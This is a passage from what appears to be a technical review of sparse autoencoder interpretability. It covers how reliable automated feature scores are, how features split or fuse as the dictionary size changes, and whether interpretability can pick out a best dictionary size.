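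They took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs for a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% when the feature was firing most strongly. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, and it mostly scored features lower than they did. That makes it less likely that Claude was relying on patterns too convoluted for people to notice. Two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, although they saw only three to five sets per feature. The judge has to be capable, since Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time.

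Intruder detection measures something noticeably different from detection. On the same features, human intruder scores correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection, perhaps partly because the judge sees which tokens matter in both intruder detection and fuzzing.

In another version, all five passages made the feature fire, but one did so at a different strength. If features were simply on or off and had one meaning, the judge could only guess which passage it was, and would be right 20% of the time. But 51% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B found the one passage that made the feature fire weakly among four that made it fire very strongly. So what a feature responds to often changes with how strongly it fires, and a single label may hide that change.

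The test still depends on which passages the judge sees. The intruder comes from passages that activate other features, and most of these will be about something unrelated, so a feature for one breed of dog and a feature for all dogs could both get full marks. The test can show that a feature is coherent, but it gives no reason to prefer the broad feature to the narrow one.

### Same features, different pipeline

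Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether a feature keeps its score when the pipeline changes. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, aimed for about 250 features in each experiment, and changed one thing at a time:

- Corpus: the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or computer code.
- Draw: five random selections of ten passages from the 100 on which the feature fires most strongly.
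- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- Paraphrase: the original label or one of three rewordings.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes between conditions. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score. An ICC near 0 means two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for two different features, and estimates can be slightly negative. By convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. The table lists results for Pythia-160M first, then Apertus-8B.

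| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label has little effect on a feature's score, except in fuzzing, where it can change the score completely. Choosing different passages makes every score unreliable. Even detection, which van der Ben and colleagues consider the most stable of the four, has ICCs of only 0.18 and 0.07 across draws of passages.

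Low agreement between corpora isn't necessarily a fault in the score, because a feature may have a clear meaning in code and hardly appear in Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. Differences between corpora also can't explain any disagreement between draws from the same corpus.

In all five draws, the explainer gave one Pythia feature nearly the same label, about algebraic equations. The feature's detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Comparing labels for similarity therefore doesn't show whether the scores are stable.

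Scores can also stay fairly high while the label changes. The explainer labeled one Apertus feature as headings on the Pile, physical descriptions on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on code. The simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. A label can score well on the dataset it came from without describing the feature in general, as with the BERT neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied.

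Rankings change as much as scores do. When only the wording of the label changed, about nine of the ten Pythia features with the highest detection scores stayed in the top ten. Between two draws, fewer than one stayed on average, and the same was true for simulation and purity. Ties partly explain this for detection. With ten firing and ten silent passages, one answer changes the score by 0.05, which is also the typical difference between features within a draw. Many features must therefore have identical scores, so which of them reach the top ten is partly arbitrary.

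### Pipeline choices against SAE types

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three types of SAE with the rest of the pipeline fixed, and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each source. The four pipeline choices together explained more of the variation than the type of SAE did, for every score and both language models. The type of SAE accounted for 3% or less in seven of the eight combinations of score and model. The exception was detection on Apertus-8B, for which they report 11% in one place and 15% in another.

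Even in that case, the best SAE depended on which score was used. The BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK, had the highest average for detection (0.70, against 0.62 for the other two) and the lowest for simulation (0.51, against 0.68 and 0.64).

The comparison is a little lopsided because it sets four pipeline choices against one property of the SAE. It also gives almost no evidence about dictionary size, since all three Pythia SAEs had 16,384 features and the Apertus SAEs had between 51,200 and 65,536. A tenfold difference in size could matter more than a difference in SAE type.

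Van der Ben and colleagues state that they tested whether the scores are consistent (reliability), not whether they measure interpretability (validity). Validity requires consistency, but consistent scores could still reflect something other than interpretability. Random networks offer one way to check for that.

They also kept the same scorer throughout. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) rescored their SAEs with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. Replacing the scorer with a related model thus seems to matter less than replacing the passages, though an unrelated model might give different results.

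### Why averages can be steady

Chanin's results look very different at first. He ran the SAEBench interpretability score five times on one SAE with about 65,000 features, changing only the random seed. The average was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. From this he calculated the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

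The factor √2 accounts for noise in both runs, and 2.78 allows for estimating that noise from only five runs. The scores of three other SAEs, for Gemma 2, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1, were about as stable.

The difference is that each of these scores is an average over 1,000 features. If the errors for different features are independent, averaging over 1,000 features divides the noise by √1,000 ≈ 32. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviation of the average was 0.002, which is compatible with the scores of single features typically moving by about 0.002 × 32 ≈ 0.06 from run to run. His runs also kept the corpus, language models and prompts the same, so they left out several of the changes that van der Ben and colleagues made.

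The two studies' findings agree where they overlap. Across van der Ben and colleagues' five draws, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on Pythia-160M and at 0.60 on Apertus-8B, but the scores and rankings of individual features changed almost completely.

Simulation is an exception. Its average on Pythia-160M was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. With more than 200 features, independent errors would move the average by only about 0.02. The averages on Apertus-8B, which used a different SAE, were nearly the same, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Purity also rose and fell in parallel in the two models. Something about each draw must have affected all the features at once. Perhaps each random seed picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100 passages.

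The ICC counts a shift shared by all features as instability within each one, so the near-zero values for simulation and purity across draws may make single features look less reliable than they are. But a shared shift wouldn't change the rankings, and those were also close to random. In their published prompt, van der Ben and colleagues ask for one number per passage, not one per token, so their simulation results may not apply to simulation as originally defined.

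### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Average scores can support a comparison between two dictionaries if the pipeline is identical and the sample is large. Chanin's data include a suitable pair of SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2. One has about 16,000 features and an average score of 0.820, and the other has about 65,000 features and an average of 0.839. The gap of 0.019 is just above the threshold for single runs. With five runs for each SAE, his formula puts the threshold at about 0.006, so the gap is very unlikely to be measurement noise.

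The larger size may not have caused the higher score. The threshold accounts for noise from rescoring the same SAE, but retraining an SAE also changes the result. To measure this effect, Chanin trained four variants of one SAE type from three random seeds each and scored them throughout training. He could confidently distinguish differences between the variants from training noise on only seven of 34 benchmark scores, and the interpretability score wasn't one of them. A comparison of sizes therefore needs several SAEs of each size, with L0 held constant or varied in the same way for each size.

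Chanin also followed four SAEs he had made deliberately different, and divided the spread between their average scores by the fluctuation of a single SAE's score between checkpoints. The ratio was 1.8 for interpretability and 14.2 for reconstruction error. The interpretability score did rise during training, as a sensible measure should. But with a ratio below 2, he considers picking the best of these SAEs from one checkpoint to be roughly a coin flip. SAEs with neighboring dictionary sizes are probably also hard to rank, since they differ less than these four.

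Larger dictionaries raise another problem, because a feature can be scored only if it fires often enough in the sampled text. To find about 250 active features, van der Ben and colleagues had to sample 300 from the Pythia SAE and 2,000 from the larger Apertus SAE. Requiring ten firing passages per feature would have removed roughly half of these active features. The average score for a large dictionary describes its more common features, and the rare ones added by its extra size are the most likely to be missing. Using more text for the larger dictionary would help, but would also change the pipeline.

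Comparisons across papers are even less reliable because the corpus, passages and prompts usually differ. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring with several draws and treating the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap in top features is less than twice what chance would produce. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the explainer, and the number of passages and draws.

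Judging a single split takes far more repetition. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one broad feature is more interpretable than the three narrow ones that replace it in a larger dictionary. Averaging over thousands of other features doesn't help, so the same few features need scoring again and again. A standard result in measurement theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability of an average over m draws:

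reliability = m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Reaching an ICC of 0.75 would take about 14 draws per feature for Pythia-160M, where the detection ICC is 0.18, and about 40 for Apertus-8B, where it is 0.07.

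## How features change as the dictionary grows

A larger dictionary splits broad features and adds ones that a smaller dictionary missed, but it can also fuse separate features into combinations. Fused features cause the most difficulty when choosing a scale by interpretability, because people can easily name a combination even if the network has no separate unit for it.

### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same one-layer network. The smallest has a single base64 feature, which seems to fire on all base64 text. The middle one has the letter, digit and ASCII features instead, which together cover about the same text. The largest has many more base64 features.

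The word "the" follows the same pattern. The 512-feature dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The 16,384-feature dictionary has narrower versions. One for machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, one for abstract algebra and topology does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory does so for "gauge" and "Lagrangian". The narrow features differ both in the texts that activate them and in their effects on the output, which suggests that the split follows a distinction in the network's own computation. Another dictionary has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

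Small dictionaries also contain some features that look odd until they split. One fires on the token "P" at the start of any word. The network would gain little from spending capacity on such a feature, since simple statistics about which token follows which could produce the same effect. In larger dictionaries, the researchers found many "P" features, each for a different context and with different effects on the output. They concluded that the network had never learned a general "P" feature and that the small dictionary had merged the specific ones. The label "the token P" is very clear, but it probably doesn't describe one of the network's own units.

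Bricken and colleagues traced how features change with dictionary size by linking features in different dictionaries that fired similarly on the same tokens. Features at one size both split and merged to form the features at the next, so they don't form a tree in which each narrow feature has one broad parent. Grouping the features of a large dictionary therefore won't necessarily give back those of a small one.

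Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features". Many of these would sit in tight clusters, because features with similar effects on the output tend to have similar directions. A smaller dictionary would approximate this set with fewer, less specific features. If they are right, finding the correct number of features is less important, because a dictionary that is too small still gives a usable summary. They also acknowledge that the question of the correct number may not be well posed.

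### Six features or nine

The conjecture assumes that a larger dictionary gets closer to the network's own units. The colored shapes that Leask and colleagues describe show how it could move further away. Suppose the network's six directions are at right angles, and the activation for a blue square is the sum of "blue" and "square", each at strength 1. The length of this activation is √2 ≈ 1.41. A dictionary with the six original features and one with the nine combinations both reconstruct it exactly, but they pay different sparsity penalties:

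| | Six features | Nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Active on a blue square | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" |
| Strengths | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |

No exact reconstruction can have a penalty below 1.41λ. Since every direction has length one, the strengths in an exact reconstruction must add up to at least the length of the activation, just as a detour can't be shorter than the straight line. The two are equal only if every active direction points along the activation. A feature dedicated to one exact combination therefore always has the lowest penalty. Such features take up more space, because ten colors and ten shapes need 20 separate features but 100 combined ones. A larger dictionary has room for the combined ones.

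The preference for combinations weakens if the parts vary in strength independently. If "blue" has strength 2 and "square" has strength 1, the "blue square" feature alone leaves a squared error of 0.5. Its loss is 0.5 + 2.12λ, compared with 3λ for the two separate features, so the six-feature dictionary has the lower loss when λ is small. A TopK SAE does not penalize strengths, so its loss does not favor "blue square" over "blue" and "square" when k = 2, but it needs the combination when k = 1.

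All fifteen features are easy to name, and the label "blue square" predicts firing as well as "blue" does. We therefore can't tell which dictionary matches the network by how easy its features are to name.

Bricken and colleagues suspect that their sparsity penalty favors combinations, such as a feature for "the" in physics texts, too strongly, but they also think the network really uses some of them. If a network represented "the" and "physics" separately, their effects on the output would add up. To make "Lagrangian" much more likely after "the" in a physics text, the network would have to make the word more likely throughout physics texts, after every "the", or both. A dedicated unit for "the" in physics allows a sharper prediction. A feature labeled "the" in physics could therefore match a unit that one network uses but be a by-product of the penalty in another.

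### Moving features between dictionaries

To find out what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues moved features from one SAE to another, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionary sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 and an L0 between 35 and 44. They also used two SAEs for a Gemma 2 model, with about 16,000 and 33,000 features.

Leask and colleagues call a feature from the larger SAE a novel feature if adding it to the smaller SAE lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, because it supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. They call it a reconstruction feature if the error rises, because the smaller SAE already represented that information and now represents it twice.

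Testing every possible combination of features would take too long, so they sorted features by direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. For GPT-2, a feature counted as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was at most 0.7. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the work, report how well this rule predicted the effect of adding each feature of the 1,536-feature SAE to the 768-feature one:

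| | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel by the rule (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction by the rule (879) | 281 | 598 |

The rule is right for 96% of the novel features but only 68% of the reconstruction features. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and the number of features that add something may be well above 657.

Even so, the smaller dictionary clearly misses things. The larger one has a feature for "make sure", but the closest match in the smaller one is about words like "suggest" and "note" and has a similarity of only 0.35. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher on text where the "make sure" feature fires than on other text, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. Adding all 657 novel features to the smaller SAE lowers its error by almost 10%. Retraining alone would probably not produce so many new features, since 94% of the features in one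 GPT-2 SAE have a match above 0.7 in another SAE of the same size.

When Leask and colleagues replaced features in the smaller SAE with the corresponding reconstruction features from the larger one, most swaps slightly raised the error but nearly all lowered L0. The larger SAE was representing much the same information with fewer active features. Sometimes one feature had split into two, as in the Bricken study. In other cases, a single feature in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, as would be expected if those features had fused.

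### An SAE for another SAE's directions

If features in large dictionaries are combinations, it should be possible to separate them into their parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs, treating each direction as an activation. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units and used an average of four units to rebuild each direction.

The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The feature for rugby broke down into units for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. The units also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each unit's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. This similarity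 supports the idea that some features in large dictionaries combine what small dictionaries represent separately.

They then tested whether a feature could be identified from its parts. A language model was given descriptions of the units active for one feature and had to choose that feature from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected by chance. But the four wrong options were random features, so the general topic was often enough to identify the right one. For example, "scientists" and "famous people" would distinguish a feature for Einstein from one for rugby, but not from one for Marie Curie. The result therefore shows that the parts are relevant to the feature, but doesn't show that they make up the whole of it.

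The meta-SAE also accounts for only about 55% of the variation in the directions. The remaining 45% might be detail that four units per direction can't capture, or it might be specific to each feature, in which case the "Einstein" feature contains something that its component units don't.

The geometry of a feature's direction also doesn't show by itself that later layers use its parts separately. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features with similar effects on the output have similar directions. A network might have a unit for Einstein that it never breaks down, but whose direction still overlaps with those of other scientists because many of the same words are likely to follow. A meta-SAE could find a "scientist" component in that direction whether or not later layers use "scientist" separately.

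### The case against canonical units

Leask and colleagues use these results to challenge the hope that SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Canonical units would have to be both complete and atomic.
2. Smaller dictionaries lack features that larger ones have, so they aren't complete.
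3. Larger dictionaries contain many combinations of simpler features, so they aren't atomic.
4. Therefore, no single dictionary size gives the canonical units.

The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is strong, but it doesn't refute Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, which is about an unlimited dictionary. The evidence for combinations is weaker, both for the reasons above and because it comes from a single GPT-2 dictionary, although Bussmann and Leask obtained similar stitching results on a third model, Pythia-410M. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

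The conclusion applies only to SAEs, even if every step is correct. A network could have canonical units that SAEs fail to find, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist. They suggest looking for other methods and, in the meantime, trying several dictionary sizes for each task.

The training loss may be enough to explain splitting. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that a dictionary must meet to be optimal when the loss includes a sparsity penalty on how strongly features fire. One condition is that no feature fires only when some other feature is also active. A feature for ASCII in base64 can fire only on base64 text, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both it and a feature for all base64. The dictionary would split "base64" even if the network represented both levels. Dorrell concludes that splitting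 isn't evidence that networks lack hierarchies. He also attributes feature absorption to this loss. In absorption, a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over.

In his analysis, the categories also become finer as the dictionary widens, until every ray of data has its own feature. A ray is a set of activations that point in the same direction and differ only in length. The detour argument for the colored shapes leads to the same conclusion. With this loss, an unlimited dictionary would therefore list the directions in the data rather than an idealized set of true features.

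### A reply: lost features that return

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea of atomic features. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that these features occur in all combinations and in sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other well-behaved dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features per input. They also prove that any such dictionary with a shorter list must use at least twice as many active features on some inputs.

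The colored shapes break the theorem's assumptions, so they don't contradict it. Each shape has exactly one color, so "blue" and "red" never occur together, and the strengths are fixed. Whether real activations vary enough to meet the assumptions is an empirical question.

Peng and colleagues predict from a related theorem that small dictionaries will learn the most common atomic features and that larger ones will keep them while adding rarer ones. They tested this with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Few broad features would survive the five doublings from 4,096 to 131,072 if growth only made features narrower.

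They also predict that broad features lost through splitting will eventually return. Suppose a dictionary has only one entry to spend on pets, dogs and cats. It will learn a general pet feature with a little dog and cat mixed in. With two entries it will learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature will fire on all pets. With three it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. In the SAEs for Google's Gemini embedding model, the feature for the initial letter "a" followed this course. The table shows the share of examples with each two-letter beginning on which it fired:

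| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the 2,048-feature dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" replaced the general feature. In the largest dictionary, the general feature reappeared and the specific ones remained.

However, Peng and colleagues changed k as well as dictionary size, using k = 32 for the smaller dictionaries and k = 128 for the largest two. When they used k = 128 for the smaller ones too, the dip disappeared. They infer that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features. The GPT-2 SAEs in the stitching study kept L0 near 40 while the dictionary grew 128-fold, so low L0 might also explain much of the fusion there, though nobody has shown that directly.

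Dorrell's proof that broad and narrow features can't coexist applies to a loss that penalizes every unit of strength, which may explain why it seems to conflict with this result. TopK adds no penalty for an extra active feature as long as the total stays within k. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* also used TopK and found families within one dictionary, each with a broad parent and several narrow children. In its smallest astronomy dictionary, children typically fired together with their parent about 11 times as often as with one another.

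Canonical units should also be unique, but the evidence that SAE features are unique is mixed. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text and found that pairs of dictionaries shared 26% to 59% of their features. The overlap was at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data. SAE features therefore depend much less on the dataset than principal components do, but a large share of them still changes with the data.

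The evidence for atomic features has other gaps. It comes from embedding models, which are a special case, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models next. They break down the features of small dictionaries using the 131,072-feature dictionary as a stand-in for the true atoms, so the analysis can't show that the larger dictionary's features are atomic. If a feature's frequency falls with the inverse square of its rank, their theorem guarantees recovery of a number of features that grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, though their simulations recovered many more.

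### Structure without a natural grain

Some features have an obvious limit to how far they can split. According to a reply under Bussmann and Leask's post, a single weekday feature in the 768-feature SAE splits into separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-feature SAE. Because there are only seven days, a dictionary with a feature for each has little left to split. Years, temperatures and shades of color have no such obvious limit.

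Networks may represent these continuous quantities as curves or surfaces, which researchers call feature manifolds. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on the simplest case, points on a circle. Each feature covered an arc, and larger dictionaries used more, shorter arcs. The loss kept falling slightly until the dictionary had dozens of features, even though a circle lies in only two dimensions.

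The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose n directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the SAE rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest directions. The average sum of strengths is then:

average sum of strengths = tan(π/n) / (π/n)

This comes to 1.27 for 4 features, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. Each finer division brings it a little closer to its lower limit of 1, so a circle has no definite number of features.

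Michaud and colleagues worry that common manifolds could use up entries that would otherwise go to rarer features. In their model, two rates determine whether this happens. One, α, describes how quickly features become rarer down the list, with the frequency of the i-th feature proportional to i^−(1+α). The other, β, describes how quickly the loss on one manifold falls as it receives more entries, in proportion to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of distinct features that a dictionary of size N discovers grows more slowly than the dictionary:

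features discovered ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, both within the range of their rough estimates, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In one of their simulations with a single very common manifold, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and their experiments give a reason to doubt it. When the points varied in both direction and distance from the center, adding features stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension. The penalty would still favor shorter arcs, so the limit presumably comes from the encoder. With a cut-off of 0.9, a feature activates on points within 26 degrees of its direction at distance 1, within 63 degrees at distance 2, and on none at distance 0.5. Since real features vary in intensity, SAEs may not be able to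 divide them very finely. Very fine division should also produce many features with nearly identical directions, but they found few in SAEs for a Gemma 2 model.

Evidence from a larger language model suggests that SAEs do break up continuous quantities to some extent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that activations for years, colors, temperatures and days of the week lie along smooth curves in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along one of these curves, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the curves matter to later layers.

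Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on the same layer. An SAE could represent a curve with a small, fixed group of features that are all active along its whole length, or it could divide the curve into separate pieces with one feature for each. The trained SAEs fell between the two, using many overlapping features that were each active on part of the curve. For years, some features fired on a particular decade and others on a particular last digit. "The 1980s" and "years ending in 7" are good labels, and labels for single years would be too. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the unit of interpretation should be the whole curve, which they try to recover by grouping features according to how they fire together.

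But a curved arrangement doesn't prove that the network lacks discrete features. Peng and colleagues point out that features with separate directions can produce a curve if their strengths rise and fall together, and they recovered curves for dates and colors from small sets of SAE features.

Where the structure is known to be discrete, the number of features can level off as the dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. In its experiment, networks with 64 neurons learned three small logic tasks, which limited the number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the number of neurons, the feature count leveled off when the sparsity penalty was strong enough and kept rising when it was weak. Too little pressure toward sparsity caused splitting here,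 whereas Peng and colleagues found that too few active features can cause it. The studies measured different things, but in both, the number or breadth of the features depended on sparsity as well as on dictionary size.

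## Whether interpretability picks out a best dictionary size

The case for choosing a dictionary size by interpretability has three premises:

1. People understand features best at some intermediate scale. Broader features mix things together, and narrower ones look like fragments.
2. Interpretability scores are highest at that scale.
3. A dictionary should have the scale that people understand best.

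If all three are true, the best size is the one with the highest score. This works only if scores rise and then fall as the dictionary grows, and if the peak stays at roughly the same size when researchers change how they score. If scores are flat, they don't identify a best size. If they only rise or only fall, the highest score belongs to the largest or smallest dictionary trained, so the result depends on which sizes researchers chose to train.

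People who choose a dictionary size for its interpretability rarely check whether interpretability peaks at that size. *Med-SegLens* chose the middle of three sizes partly for interpretability. It reports the reconstruction error, explained variance and share of dead features for each size, but no interpretability score, so it doesn't show that interpretability peaks at the middle size.

### The middle level of human categories

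Psychology offers some support for the idea of a best intermediate scale. A poodle is also a dog and an animal, but most people shown a picture of one will call it a dog. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues called this middle level the basic level. Asked what the members of a category have in common, people listed few attributes for broad categories such as furniture, many for basic categories such as chair, and only slightly more for narrow ones such as kitchen chair. People also tended to name pictures at the basic level and were fastest at confirming that a picture belonged to a basic category.

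These findings are mostly about which name comes to mind first and how fast, while interpretability scores measure how accurately people can predict when a feature will fire. Someone who knows what a poodle is can probably predict a poodle feature about as well as a dog feature, even if "dog" comes to mind sooner. So the scores needn't peak at the basic level.

The basic level also varies with knowledge. Rosch and colleagues expected "maple" and "trout" to be basic categories, but their participants treated "tree" and "fish" as basic. A dictionary whose size suited those participants might be too coarse for a botanist. Many features of language models also don't belong to any familiar hierarchy. For example, it's hard to say what the basic level would be for a feature that represents "the" in writing about topology.

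One dictionary can also have features at very different levels. If common patterns split before rare ones, a dictionary just large enough to have a feature for dogs may already have a hundred features for "the" in different contexts. In that case, no single size would put every feature at its basic level.

### Topic models with 50, 100 and 150 topics

Researchers who used topic models faced a similar choice long before SAEs. A topic model learns topics from a collection of documents. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each document is a mixture of topics. The researcher sets the number of topics, much as the trainer of an SAE sets the dictionary size. Researchers commonly compared models by measuring how well each model predicted the words in unseen documents.

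In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether topic models that predict better also have topics that make more sense to people. They trained three types of model with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 articles from the New York Times and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Paid online workers then did two tasks, with eight workers per item.

In word intrusion, which Paulo and Belrose later adapted for SAEs, a worker sees six words and tries to pick the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", the intruder, "apple", is easy to find. A topic's score is the share of workers who find the intruder. One topic about politics included "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked that word instead of the intruder.

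In topic intrusion, a worker sees the title and opening sentences of a document along with four topics. Three are the topics to which the model gives the most weight in that document, and the worker has to find the other one. The score depends on how wrong the worker's choice is according to the model:

score = average of ln(weight of the true intruder / weight of the chosen topic)

If the true intruder has a weight of 1% and a worker picks a topic with a weight of 20%, the score is ln(0.01/0.20) ≈ −3.0. If every worker finds the intruder, the score is 0.

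Prediction improved with every increase in the number of topics, for all three types of model and both collections, so, like reconstruction error in SAEs, it gave no reason to stop adding topics. Interpretability often declined. Word intrusion scores tended to fall as prediction improved for each type of model, and Chang and colleagues suggest that finer topics are less useful to people. On topic intrusion, the number of topics made almost no difference for two of the types. Scores for the third, the correlated topic model, which generally predicted best and did worst with the human judges, fell as prediction improved.

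The study clearly shows that a better fit to the data doesn't guarantee more interpretable units, but it's weaker evidence about the best number of units. Each trend line is based on only three sizes, and the researchers don't report that the middle size did best. If finer topics really are harder for people to interpret, the criterion would favor 50 topics, the smallest number in the study, or perhaps even fewer.

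Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) tested smaller numbers of topics in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*. They trained six types of topic model with about 10, 25 and 50 topics on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals, and five philosophy students did the word intrusion task. The students were usually most accurate with the fewest topics. For one type of model, accuracy fell from 100% with 10 topics to 82% with 54, and for another it fell from 90% with 10 to 75% with 51. But for LDA, one of the oldest and best-known types, accuracy was higher with 54 topics than with 10. Prouteau and colleagues consider the effect of the number of topics unclear and think settling it would take far more annotations.

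They also computed an automated coherence score from how often a topic's top words occur together. For all six types of model, this score was higher with about 50 topics than with 10. The automated score and the students' scores are both supposed to measure whether a topic's words belong together, but a researcher using the automated score would have chosen a large number of topics, while one using the students' scores would usually have chosen a small number.

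The choice of intruder affects the result too. The students were somewhat less accurate when the intruder was close in meaning to the topic's words (a correlation of −0.145). If splitting a topic makes the intruders more similar to its words, scores could fall even though the topics are just as coherent.

Prouteau and colleagues recommend using the purpose of the research and human judgment to choose the number of topics. They suggest that 10 to 25 topics may be enough for an overview of the philosophy of science, while a study of particular theories of scientific explanation may need many more. On this view, no single number is best, even for one collection of documents and one group of readers.

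### Scores that barely change with size

In the early SAE study *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that dictionary size had almost no effect on interpretability. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on the 512-dimensional activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M. They scored features by simulation, using GPT-4 to explain the features and GPT-3.5 to score the explanations. Average scores were similar across sizes, including for dictionaries with fewer than 512 features.

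Cunningham and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer large dictionaries. If the features are about equally interpretable at every size, a larger dictionary explains more of the activation without being harder to interpret. But the choice then depends on reconstruction error, and the larger dictionary will always be preferred as long as the error keeps falling. They also varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Because the curve had no bend, they saw some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations down into sparse parts, though they thought confirming this would take many more experiments.

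Later results slightly favor larger dictionaries. Tian and colleagues cite SAEBench for the claim that wider SAEs have more interpretable features. In Chanin's data, the wider of the two Gemma 2 SAEs is also more interpretable, although retraining alone could explain that gap. None of these results shows a peak at a middle size. If anything, they suggest training the largest dictionary possible, which runs against the worry that features can become too fine.

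### A dog feature labeled "animals"

Scores could also be flat because the test barely registers errors of scale. Suppose a feature fires only on dogs, but the explainer labels it "animals". In detection scoring, all the firing passages are about dogs, and dogs are animals, so the scorer gets every one of them right. If the silent passages are a random sample and 5% of them mention some other animal, the scorer is wrong about those and right about the other 95%:

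balanced accuracy = ½ × (100% + 95%) = 97.5%

If all the silent passages are about other animals, the scorer gets every one of them wrong:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%

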